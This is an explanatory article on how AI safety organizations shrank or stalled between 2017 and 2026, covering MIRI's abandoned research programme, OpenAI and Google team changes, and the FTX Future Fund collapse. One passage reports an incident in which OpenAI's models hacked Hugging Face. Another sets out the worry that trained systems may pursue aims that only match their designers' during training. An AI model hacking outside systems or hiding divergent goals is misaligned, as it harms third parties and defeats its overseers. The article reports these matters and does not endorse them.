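# Contractions, hiring freezes and stalled growth at AI safety organizations

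## What counts as a contraction, and how lost capacity is measured

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. People in the field prove theorems, run experiments on existing models, test new ones before release and advise governments. Until the mid-2010s, most of them worked at a few small institutes. By 2026 the field was many times larger, and charities, universities, AI companies and governments all employed people in it.

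Some of the best-known AI safety groups shrank or closed between 2020 and 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, gave up its main research programme. The University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dissolved several safety teams, and the US government's AI Safety Institute lost staff and changed its name twice. Many smaller groups lost money they were counting on when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

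A contraction is a fall in an organization's staff, spending or scope of work, whether its leaders chose it or were forced into it. Growth has stalled when staff numbers stay flat even though the organization had planned to grow or had enough work to justify growing. In either case, how much safety work is lost overall depends on what the organization could do before and where its people and money went afterwards.

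### Who does the work, and who can end it

Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all employ safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of divisions among researchers on responsible AI, drew its sample of safety papers from a list that includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta alongside small nonprofits, university centres and the UK AI Security Institute. Papers from these groups may look alike, but the groups get their money from different sources, and different people have the power to close them.

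| Kind of group | Examples | Who pays | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent nonprofit | MIRI, Redwood Research, METR | Foundations and individual donors | Its board, or in practice a main funder who stops giving |
| University institute | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley), Future of Humanity Institute (Oxford, until 2024) | Largely outside grants, which the university administers | The faculty or university, even while grant money remains |
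| Company team | Safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | The company | Its executives, often at short notice |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, US AI Safety Institute and its successors | Taxpayers | Ministers or agency heads, or a legislature that withholds the money |

The nonprofits depend on a few grantmakers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, lists four: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A nonprofit that gets half its income from a single funder can lose half its staff because of a decision its own board had no part in.

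The categories also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute employs researchers and also funds outside research, so a cut there would affect outside groups too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records its seed grants of up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in all, for projects to protect society's systems against harm from AI. The same report notes a pledge of $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of OpenAI, to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. The pledge is far larger than the British grants, but it can't pay salaries until grantees receive the money.

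### Four events that headlines run together

When a headline announces that a company has "gutted" its safety staff, any of four things may have happened.

An organization can contract by dismissing people. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three posts are few for a company of OpenAI's size, but the damage depends more on what the three researchers knew, whether OpenAI fills their posts, and how the colleagues who stayed now behave than on the number of posts lost.

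An employer may also dissolve a team and keep everyone in it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, since senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological risk, cyber risk and the other subjects. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for each subject all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ on whether it is still a team. If Constantin is right that no single team now looks at all the risks together, OpenAI has lost capacity that a staff count would not show.

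A hiring freeze attracts less notice because the organization shrinks gradually, through ordinary turnover. A group of 20 that loses 15% of its people each year and cannot replace them has 17 after one year and about 12 after three. People with the best offers elsewhere often leave first, so average skill may fall too. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, four years before the institute closed, but only the closure made the news.

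Finally, a group can keep its size but change its purpose or its place in the organization. In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people was to leave DeepMind for the global affairs organization, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also lists access as a concern.

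These are forecasts by worried employees, and the team may do well after the move. But Google itself argued in 2024 that being close to the models makes safety work better. If so, the move out of DeepMind weakens the team's work even if all 90 people keep their jobs.

The events can also overlap. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a merger of OpenAI's safety and research groups under a new vice president in July 2026, at the same time as the departure of Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety. It is hard to tell from outside how far the change in reporting lines caused the departure, or the reverse.

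### Four measures of capacity

Capacity is what a group can do. It has at least four parts, and a group can lose any one of them without losing the others.

Most accounts of capacity put people and their skills first. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work and looks to IT consulting firms, which employ about three million people, for more of it. It estimates from LinkedIn résumés how many consultants could do machine learning research, then gives consultancies a work trial lasting several days, because a résumé is weak evidence that someone can do the job. A headcount is likewise weak evidence of how much skill a group has lost. Ten departures from a group of 40 might remove a quarter of its skill, or nearly all of it if the ten include the only people who understood the main project.

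Funding pays for salaries and for the large amounts of computing power that experiments on large models require. Computing power hardly matters to a group that does theoretical mathematics, but halving the computing budget of a team that trains models to see how they go wrong can stop half its experiments, even if no jobs are cut.

Access to unreleased models is harder to buy. Researchers who can examine a model only after its release will find its dangerous behaviour too late to prevent that release. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that some research may be missing because researchers lack access to the advanced systems they need. It recommends that governments encourage companies to give outsiders access before release, for example through tax incentives. Company teams usually have this access already but may lose it in a reorganization,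 while nonprofits and government institutes have to negotiate for it.

Authority is the power to act on findings by delaying a release, requiring a repair, or publishing a result that embarrasses the employer. It can't be measured directly, so it has to be inferred from reporting lines and from what happened when a group objected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that publishing research on the risks of advanced AI had become harder inside the company, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the researchers who stayed lost capacity without any change in their number.

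A safety team can lose much of its capacity without losing any staff. Suppose a company has a safety team of 20 that receives every new model six weeks before release, runs its own experiments and can delay a launch. The company then moves the team to its public affairs department. All 20 people stay, at the same pay, but they now see each model on the day the public does, must apply to another department for computing time, and send their reports to someone who cannot stop a launch. The team can still write good papers about released models, but it can no longer do the work it was created for, which was catching problems before release.

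Suppose a nonprofit of ten people closes. Six take the main project, with its code and data, to a university. Two join a government institute to do similar work, and two leave for jobs unrelated to AI. The organization's headcount has fallen by 100% and its name goes onto lists of failures, but eight of the ten still work on AI safety. The field has lost two researchers, some months of work to disruption, and whatever the ten could do only as a team.

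### Gross loss and net loss

The nonprofit's gross loss, meaning what left the organization, was ten people. Its net loss, meaning what left the field, was two. In general:

*net loss = gross loss − what continues elsewhere in the field*

Calculating the field's net loss means subtracting the people who stay in the field from those who leave an organization. This requires a record of where people went, which announcements of departures rarely include. Skills, access and authority also need separate calculations, because people can take their skills to a new employer but not their access or authority. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, counted him as another loss to the company. Brundage planned to continue policy research in the nonprofit sector, so the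 field's net loss was about zero in people, but it may well have been larger in access and authority, since someone outside a company does not sit in its meetings.

Replacement hiring makes the field's lost capacity harder to add up. If OpenAI fills a vacancy by hiring from a nonprofit, the same loss moves to the nonprofit. The field makes up the loss only when someone from outside it fills the last vacancy in the chain, and newcomers take time to become as useful as the people they replace.

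What counts as a loss also depends on how the field is defined. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts only research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excludes nearer concerns such as effects on jobs. Under that definition, a researcher who moves from studying extinction risk to studying unemployment has left the field, though a broader definition would still include them. The nonprofit Ought is harder to classify. It began with research on aligning AI with human intentions, and in 2023 it moved most of its staff into Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant. Whether that is a net loss depends on how much Elicit's product helps with safety, which reasonable people will estimate differently.

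### Runway

A nonprofit's leaders usually see a contraction coming, because they watch their runway, the time for which the organization can operate on its reserves:

*runway in years = reserves ÷ yearly spending*

A group with $3 million in the bank that spends $1.5 million a year has a runway of two years. If it hires five people at a full cost of $150,000 a year each, its annual spending rises to $2.25 million and its runway drops to 16 months. A clawback, a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy, can shorten the runway by reducing the money in the bank. If the group hired no one but had to return $1 million, its runway would also drop to 16 months.

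The formula assumes that no more money arrives. A group with $900,000 a year in dependable donations uses up only $600,000 of its reserves each year, so they would last five years. The formula's stricter figure is still more useful when a main funder might withdraw, since it gives the time left if all giving stops. The formula does not measure the loss of money that a group expected but never received. If a promised grant falls through, the group's reserves and spending don't change, but it may have to cancel every hire it had planned.

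Directors cannot wait for the runway to reach zero, because the organization owes notice, severance and rent. A responsible board therefore stops hiring early and may begin a wind-down, the planned closing of the organization, with months of money left. The runway formula means little for company teams and government institutes, which have no reserves of their own and can plan only as far as the next budget or reorganization.

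### What the evidence can and cannot support

Few groups publish headcounts, so outsiders count the names on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles. These sources lag behind events and omit contractors, and a person listed by two groups is counted twice. Company teams are the hardest to count because a company can change the size of its "safety staff" by relabeling employees. A reported fall from 30 people to 16 is therefore more credible when the report includes names.

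Leavers and employers also explain the same departure differently, and each has an interest in the explanation. OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", while the researchers argued that their removal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, CBS News reported. Both statements can be true, because the researchers may have broken a rule and their colleagues may still conclude that speaking up is dangerous. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned from OpenAI and only suspected that they shared his reasons, so his account is good evidence of why he left but weaker evidence of why the others did.

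Secondary sources can also repeat disputed claims as fact. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states as fact that the Preparedness team was disbanded, although OpenAI denies it. Anyone who used such a database to count dissolved teams would include that one without knowing of the dispute.

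The largest gap in the record is hiring that never happened. Closures are often documented, and *Map of AI Safety v2*, a guide to the field's organizations and projects, includes a "graveyard" for discontinued ones. No such list exists for unfilled posts. Any history of contractions will therefore lean towards groups that closed or lost well-known people, and will undercount those that merely failed to grow. If an institute was not free to hire in 2021, the jobs it would have advertised go unrecorded unless someone who worked there writes about them later.

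## MIRI plans to double its research team, then gives up its main programme, 2017–2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told donors that it expected to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021. That year it had plenty of money and was free to hire, but its leaders had just lost faith in the research the new hires were meant to speed up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in 2013 and is now based in Berkeley. Its staff work on alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. For years they concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals. One of their best-known results, logical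 induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

MIRI was small, spending about $1.75 million in 2016. Its leaders changed their strategy the next spring because they had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) pointed to AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. MIRI planned to explore new and very preliminary research directions, keep that work private through at least late 2017, and hire software engineers to build and test the ideas.

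### An alternative to gradient descent

Nearly all modern AI comes out of a training method called gradient descent. A neural network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program gives the network an example, measures how wrong its answer is, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps:

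*new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight*

After enough of these steps, the network may play Go superbly. But nobody chose the mechanism it uses to find good moves, and an engineer can't read that mechanism from the weights the way they would read an ordinary program.

MIRI's researchers worried about what such a mechanism might be aiming at. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the worry in *2018 Update* by analogy with evolution (Soares, 2018). Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced human beings, who have goals of their own and use birth control. Training that rewards good behaviour might likewise produce a system whose aims only happen to match its designers' aims during training. The mismatch would hardly matter in a Go program, but Soares thought it could be catastrophic in a system smarter than its makers.

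So MIRI looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", a general way for computers to search for good solutions that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but that people could understand from the start. The researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into programs they could experiment on. They were not trying to match the speed or efficiency of existing methods, and Soares wrote that their methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together before it runs.

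MIRI hoped this would produce understanding more than a product, which Soares called "deconfusion". A ten-year-old who asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out a coherent theory that any student can now learn. Soares believed that AI researchers were similarly confused about words like "optimization" and "aiming", and that nobody could reliably aim a powerful system until someone cleared this up.

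Progress of this kind is hard to measure, so a project can be failing for quite a while before even the people running it are sure. Soares conceded that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work, and that the case for it rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### A team of 20

The new research directions also changed whom MIRI could usefully employ. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and MIRI knew no way to speed it up with anyone else. Soares now believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could make progress on the new research, and the growth plan depended on that belief.

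In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly and then stay at 13 to 17 researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credited supporters' generosity during that year's cryptocurrency boom with making the larger plan affordable. About halfway through the two years, the research team had grown by only two. MIRI (2019) later reported a gain of eight, with a ninth researcher due in February 2020 who would bring the team to 20. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021, for a total of about 30.

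MIRI came within one person of a hiring target that it had called "by no means an easy hiring problem", so a failure to recruit did not cause its later problems.

Results came more slowly than new hires. Soares had written in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and in the same 2019 appeal he said that progress had been "slower than expected" but steady. As an example of steady progress, he cited the discovery that order theory, a branch of mathematics about rankings and comparisons, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into sorting out his own frameworks, but expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

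### The reversal of December 2020

A year after the appeal, MIRI (2020) published a strategy update by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, in which Soares judged that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI had carried out the work badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

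Which explanation is right matters to anyone considering work on the same problem. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a better-run group might succeed with the same ideas. If the theory was flawed, such a group should avoid those ideas, and if the domain is too hard, it would need far more people or time than MIRI had. Soares did say that he lost hope partly because of the slow pace. He thought that alignment researchers needed to succeed before AGI arrived, and that a line of work moving too slowly to do so was worth giving up even if it might succeed eventually.

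Bourgon divided the affected staff into those leaving MIRI because its direction no longer suited their skills, those trying to rescue the 2017 work, and those moving to other experiments. He gave no numbers for any group, so it is impossible to say how much MIRI's staff shrank. The update also had no more information about the ten further hires.

In March 2020, during the pandemic, MIRI moved much of its operation out of Berkeley to more rural places. According to MIRI, many of the researchers who lived and worked together there found that they tested ideas faster and changed course more readily. Bourgon described the retreat from the 2017 directions as the biggest of these changes. If he is right, the move may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway, given how Soares already felt about the results in 2019.

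### Was it money?

The table compares MIRI's spending with its plans, and includes its net assets to help check whether a shortage of money limited its growth. The spending figures come from MIRI's announcements, including the 2018 estimate in that year's fundraiser post, MIRI (2018). The balance-sheet figures come from Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes them.

| Year | Planned spending | Actual or estimated spending | Net assets at year's end |
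|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1M–2.5M | $2.1M | $7.6M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | $8.9M |
| 2019 | $3.5M, later raised to $4.8M | about $6M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $6.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $6M–7.5M | between $5.4M and $7.7M | $29.6M |

In 2022 spending fell to $5.4 million, the lowest for any year from 2019 to 2023, according to MIRI (2024). That was 30% below the 2020 peak.

By the time of the December 2020 update, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. This was less than MIRI spent, but more was presumably on its way, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $7.7 million in 2020, nearly three times its 2019 grant of $2.65 million. MIRI's net assets rose over the year. By the end of the year, they would have covered about 17 months of spending at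 the midpoint of the range MIRI expected for 2021, close to the 18-month runway it had aimed for in 2017.

MIRI also chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Bourgon said that support had already been strong and that he would rather make the case to donors once the plans were more solid. Passing up its main chance to ask for money suggests that MIRI was not cutting research for lack of funds.

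In May 2021, five months after the reversal, two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI about $20 million. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous gift of $15.6 million and one of $4.4 million from Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The anonymous donor let MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of the larger gift each year through 2024, with the rest available in 2025. About $13.1 million of MIRI's assets was therefore set aside for later years at the end of 2021, which still left about $16.5 million, or three years of spending at the 2022 rate. MIRI could easily have paid for ten more researchers, but it reduced its spending instead.

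Money had made MIRI's growth possible, but the decision to end the programme was about the research. MIRI's leaders might have acted because they expected donors to tire eventually of a secret project without results, but neither their own accounts nor the donors' actions show any sign of this.

The 30% fall probably overstates the loss of research capacity, because spending in 2020 exceeded the $6.8 million plan largely due to the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. Measured from the plan, the fall to 2022 is about 21%. Salaries made up the vast majority of MIRI's expenses, so even the smaller figure suggests that it lost people, or at least posts. At its 2022 low, MIRI was still spending about two and a half times what it had spent in 2017. It did not hold another fundraiser until 2025, by which time it had closed its agent foundations team and turned to policy.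 MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its reserves roughly tripled after that fundraiser.

### The people who left and the work that went on

At least three former staff members went on to other AI organizations. Buck Shlegeris, who had divided his time between recruiting and MIRI's undisclosed research, has worked since mid-2021 at Redwood Research, also an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and is now its chief executive, according to his staff biography, *Buck Shlegeris*. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer whom MIRI had hired to work on programming languages that are both efficient and highly reliable, became head of software at Groq, a maker of AI chips. He wrote that he was trying to make hardware that already accelerates AI more useful for the kinds of things he thought people could reason about. Evan Hubinger, who had set out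 his plans in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, announced in January 2023 that he was joining Anthropic.

Shlegeris and Hubinger stayed in the field, while Kmett mostly left it. Hubinger left MIRI two years after the reversal and had published most of his research, so his departure may have had little to do with the failed project. Three people with public careers are a poor sample of a group of 20. The engineers MIRI hired for the private work were less visible from the start, and few people outside MIRI would have noticed if some of them went back to ordinary software jobs.

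MIRI scaled back the directions it had begun in 2017, but its older mathematical work on agent foundations continued, which readers of the 2020 update often missed. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames in 2020. Standard models treat an agent and its environment as separate things joined by a fixed channel. Garrabrant treated the boundary between them as one of many ways to divide a situation, which makes it possible to ask, for example, when part of an agent is itself an agent. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered, which ordinary probabilistic reasoning handles badly. In May 2021 MIRI announced a "major new result" by Garrabrant, finite factored sets.

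Thomas Kwa also joined Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett on a small research team in September 2022, and three others followed over the next months. The team was still far smaller than the 30-person engineering effort in the 2019 plan. It started from the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve but its good behaviour doesn't keep up. Soares mentored the team by talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Kwa calls this format "pretty strange" in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*.

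### What secrecy cost

The private work is harder to assess because MIRI published almost none of it. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them.

Soares gave several reasons for keeping research private. One was that an advance in understanding might help people build AGI faster as well as more safely. He said MIRI could not tell in advance whether its insights would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes computations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He added that researchers who worried about speeding up AGI tended to avoid promising ideas, and that they reported thinking more freely in meetings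 whose contents they knew would stay private. Writing papers also took time, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished thoughts.

He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism, work with outsiders and persuade donors. Judging by its hiring and income over the next three years, the harm to recruitment and fundraising was bearable. The loss of criticism may have been more serious, because if the theory was flawed, an outside mathematician might have seen the flaw in 2018, before MIRI had spent most of the money.

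Secrecy may also have hindered work inside MIRI. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, recalled that many colleagues were on secret projects and that staff were told not to ask one another what they were working on. She wrote that they were supposed to go to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Soares replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, though he felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. His examples did not concern the rule about asking. Taylor left before most of the engineers arrived, so her account can't show that the rule still held in 2020. A comment under Hubinger's post describes a more relaxed policy, in which work should be public if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. If the rule did persist, it could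 plausibly be one of the "implementation failures" that Soares did not rule out, since it would have kept researchers from spotting one another's mistakes.

The argument about half-finished thoughts looks weaker after the project's end than it did in 2018. Soares likened MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who understood electromagnetism by intuition and filled hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists, he said, could wait for Maxwell, but Maxwell himself worked from Faraday's writing. MIRI's abandoned work has no outside readers, so unless someone who was there writes it up, a later group could spend years on the same approach without learning where it fails. There is still an argument for silence, because Soares and others at MIRI kept some hope in the underlying theory, and if it is sound, publishing it might still be dangerous.

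In a 2025 comment under a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called "the research push of 2020/2021" the right bet but said that it had produced "(essentially) nothing". His dates are a little late for the 2017 programme, so he may have meant its last phase or an attempt to rescue it. If he meant the whole programme, the public record mainly lacks an explanation of why it failed. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, and the 2017 directions were its largest focus, but it has not said what share went to them.

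A potential donor in the same discussion had suggested that, for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could state how many hours went into them, what class of project they were and whether they were still active. Sabien answered that MIRI published no complete list of its outputs and budgets because it wanted room to try odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared helping others build dangerous AI. He said donors who needed to know exactly what their money would fund should give MIRI less.

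## The FTX Future Fund collapses and its grantees lose expected money, 2022–2023

MIRI cut back its research while it had enough money in the bank to last for years. Two years later, many other AI safety groups and independent researchers lost the money for work they wanted to do, all within a week, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt.

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019. He supported effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Fortune (2022) reported on 14 November that he had promised to give away his whole fortune, which one estimate put at more than $22 billion. In late February 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of his business, launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI and pandemics were among its main subjects. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion in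 2022, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023).

### Fast money for small groups

The fund's staff wanted to test how quickly a small team could give money away well. They opened a public call for applications on 28 February, received more than 1,700 in three weeks and funded 69, about 4%. They also recruited over 100 "regrantors", people with good contacts in a field, and gave each a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors could recommend anyone for a grant. The staff checked each recommendation for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually answered within 72 hours.

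By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, nearly four times what MIRI spent in all of 2022. Regrantors had proposed 60 of the 76, and these averaged about $180,000, enough to pay one or two researchers for a year. Many of the recipients must therefore have been individuals or very small groups with almost no reserves and no lawyer.

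### The week of the collapse

In early November the news site CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. They wrote in an open letter that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had committed to (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

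Open Philanthropy, by then the only other very large funder of AI safety work, had no money in FTX. But in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new grants in the areas it shared with the Future Fund, including AI risk. He expected the pause to last about a month. On 16 November, six days after the resignations, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in those areas, though it did not yet know how strict it would be in awarding grants.

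### Sorting the totals

News reports from the time give totals for FTX's giving that differ by a factor of four, because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Part that went to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| $132M | Future Fund grants and investments in all causes by mid-June 2022 | About $20M |
| $160M | Future Fund pledges to all causes by November 2022 | No separate figure |
| $530M | Money that FTX and its executives gave or promised to AI-related groups, including investments | About $30M |

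The New York Times reported the largest figure, more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations, and *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats it. Of that total, $500 million bought shares in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so, the same amount that the article says the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, comes to a little more than $400,000 each when divided among 70 groups. Including the Anthropic investment would raise the average to about $7.5 million, enough to run MIRI for more than a year.

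Anthropic kept the $500 million invested in it when FTX failed. Fortune (2022) reported on 15 November that Bankman-Fried had led the company's $580 million investment round. The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects the failed company's assets and pays its creditors. In 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. The biggest item in the headline total therefore cost AI safety research little or nothing, and the stake contributed substantially to repaying FTX's customers.

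The two smaller totals are easy to reconcile. In June the fund's staff expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, which would have raised the total from $132 million to $157 million, close to the $160 million in pledges that Fortune reported in November. The $30 million for AI safety includes promises as well as payments, and it isn't clear how much FTX had paid.

These figures leave out the money people expected. If the fund had spent $1 billion a year and AI had kept its 15% share, AI safety would have received $150 million a year, five times what it was given or promised. That was an upper limit, and nobody had a contract for it. Still, anyone deciding in the summer of 2022 whether to leave a job and start a safety group would have had good reason to think money would be easy to find.

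### How a bankruptcy reaches a grantee

Grantees could lose money that FTX had promised but not yet paid, because after the bankruptcy they could at best claim it alongside FTX's other creditors.

A grantee could also have to return money it had already received. Bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments made before the filing, so that a failing company can't give away money it owes to others. The estate can most easily claw back payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant those made after about 13 August 2022. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass, discusses a grant to find and train research analysts that fell outside that window but could still be clawed back under a longer one.

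The longer window comes from fraudulent-transfer law, and goes back two years under the federal statute and often about four under state law. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. An estate can recover a payment if the donor made it to cheat creditors, or if the donor was insolvent and got too little in return. A charity had given FTX nothing in return for its grant, unlike a supplier who had sold it computers in good faith.

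Congress passed a law in 1998 that protects some donations, but only those made by individuals. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Berkeley nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has argued that extending it to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that this would not have helped FTX's grantees much, since the protection does not apply where the donor intended to defraud. The commenter also argued on grounds of fairness that a charity that has spent a tainted donation has at least done some of its work, while the people whose money it was have got nothing.

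Finally, a grantee could lose money it had planned on but never been promised, such as a renewal or a first grant from the Future Fund in 2023. Courts had no role in these losses, which do not appear on any list of creditors.

Suppose a nonprofit has $1.2 million in the bank in October 2022 and spends $100,000 a month, so it has 12 months of runway. FTX provided $400,000 of that money in the spring and has promised another $600,000 for January, which the nonprofit plans to use to hire four researchers at a full cost of $150,000 each.

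When FTX fails, the $600,000 is gone. The nonprofit still has 12 months of runway if it cancels all four jobs. Its lawyer then advises it to set the $400,000 aside in case the estate asks for it, which leaves $800,000, or eight months. If two of the new researchers have already signed contracts, spending rises to $125,000 a month and the runway falls to a little over six months. The directors also need to keep back perhaps three months of spending in case they have to close. Within a few weeks, and before hearing from the estate, they have gone from a year of security and a plan to grow to having three months to find a new funder, and the largest one has just paused most new grants.

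The FTX estate might never write to the nonprofit, but the directors couldn't know that until the estate's time to sue ran out in November 2024, long after the nonprofit would have needed the money.

### Clawback in practice

Some grantees acted before anyone demanded the money back. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on alignment, had received $1.25 million earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. ARC said this decision was particularly easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would never otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative costs.

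ARC had said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got their money back, and most of them did, if their holdings are valued at prices on the day of the bankruptcy. In May 2024 the estate expected to pay the vast majority about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). But customers missed most of the later rise in the price of bitcoin, as Marginal Revolution noted, so someone who had held a bitcoin on the exchange in 2022 could reasonably say they were not made whole.

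The largest repayment on record from the effective altruism movement came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several of the movement's organizations. They paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. In *Quick takes*, Habryka compared this with the British charity regulator's statement, which gave a repayment of $4,246,503, and thought the two accounts conflicted. The amounts, at least, are consistent, because the American charity had received the other $22.54 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers working on risks to humanity's survival, announced that it had also returned all its FTX money under a settlement.

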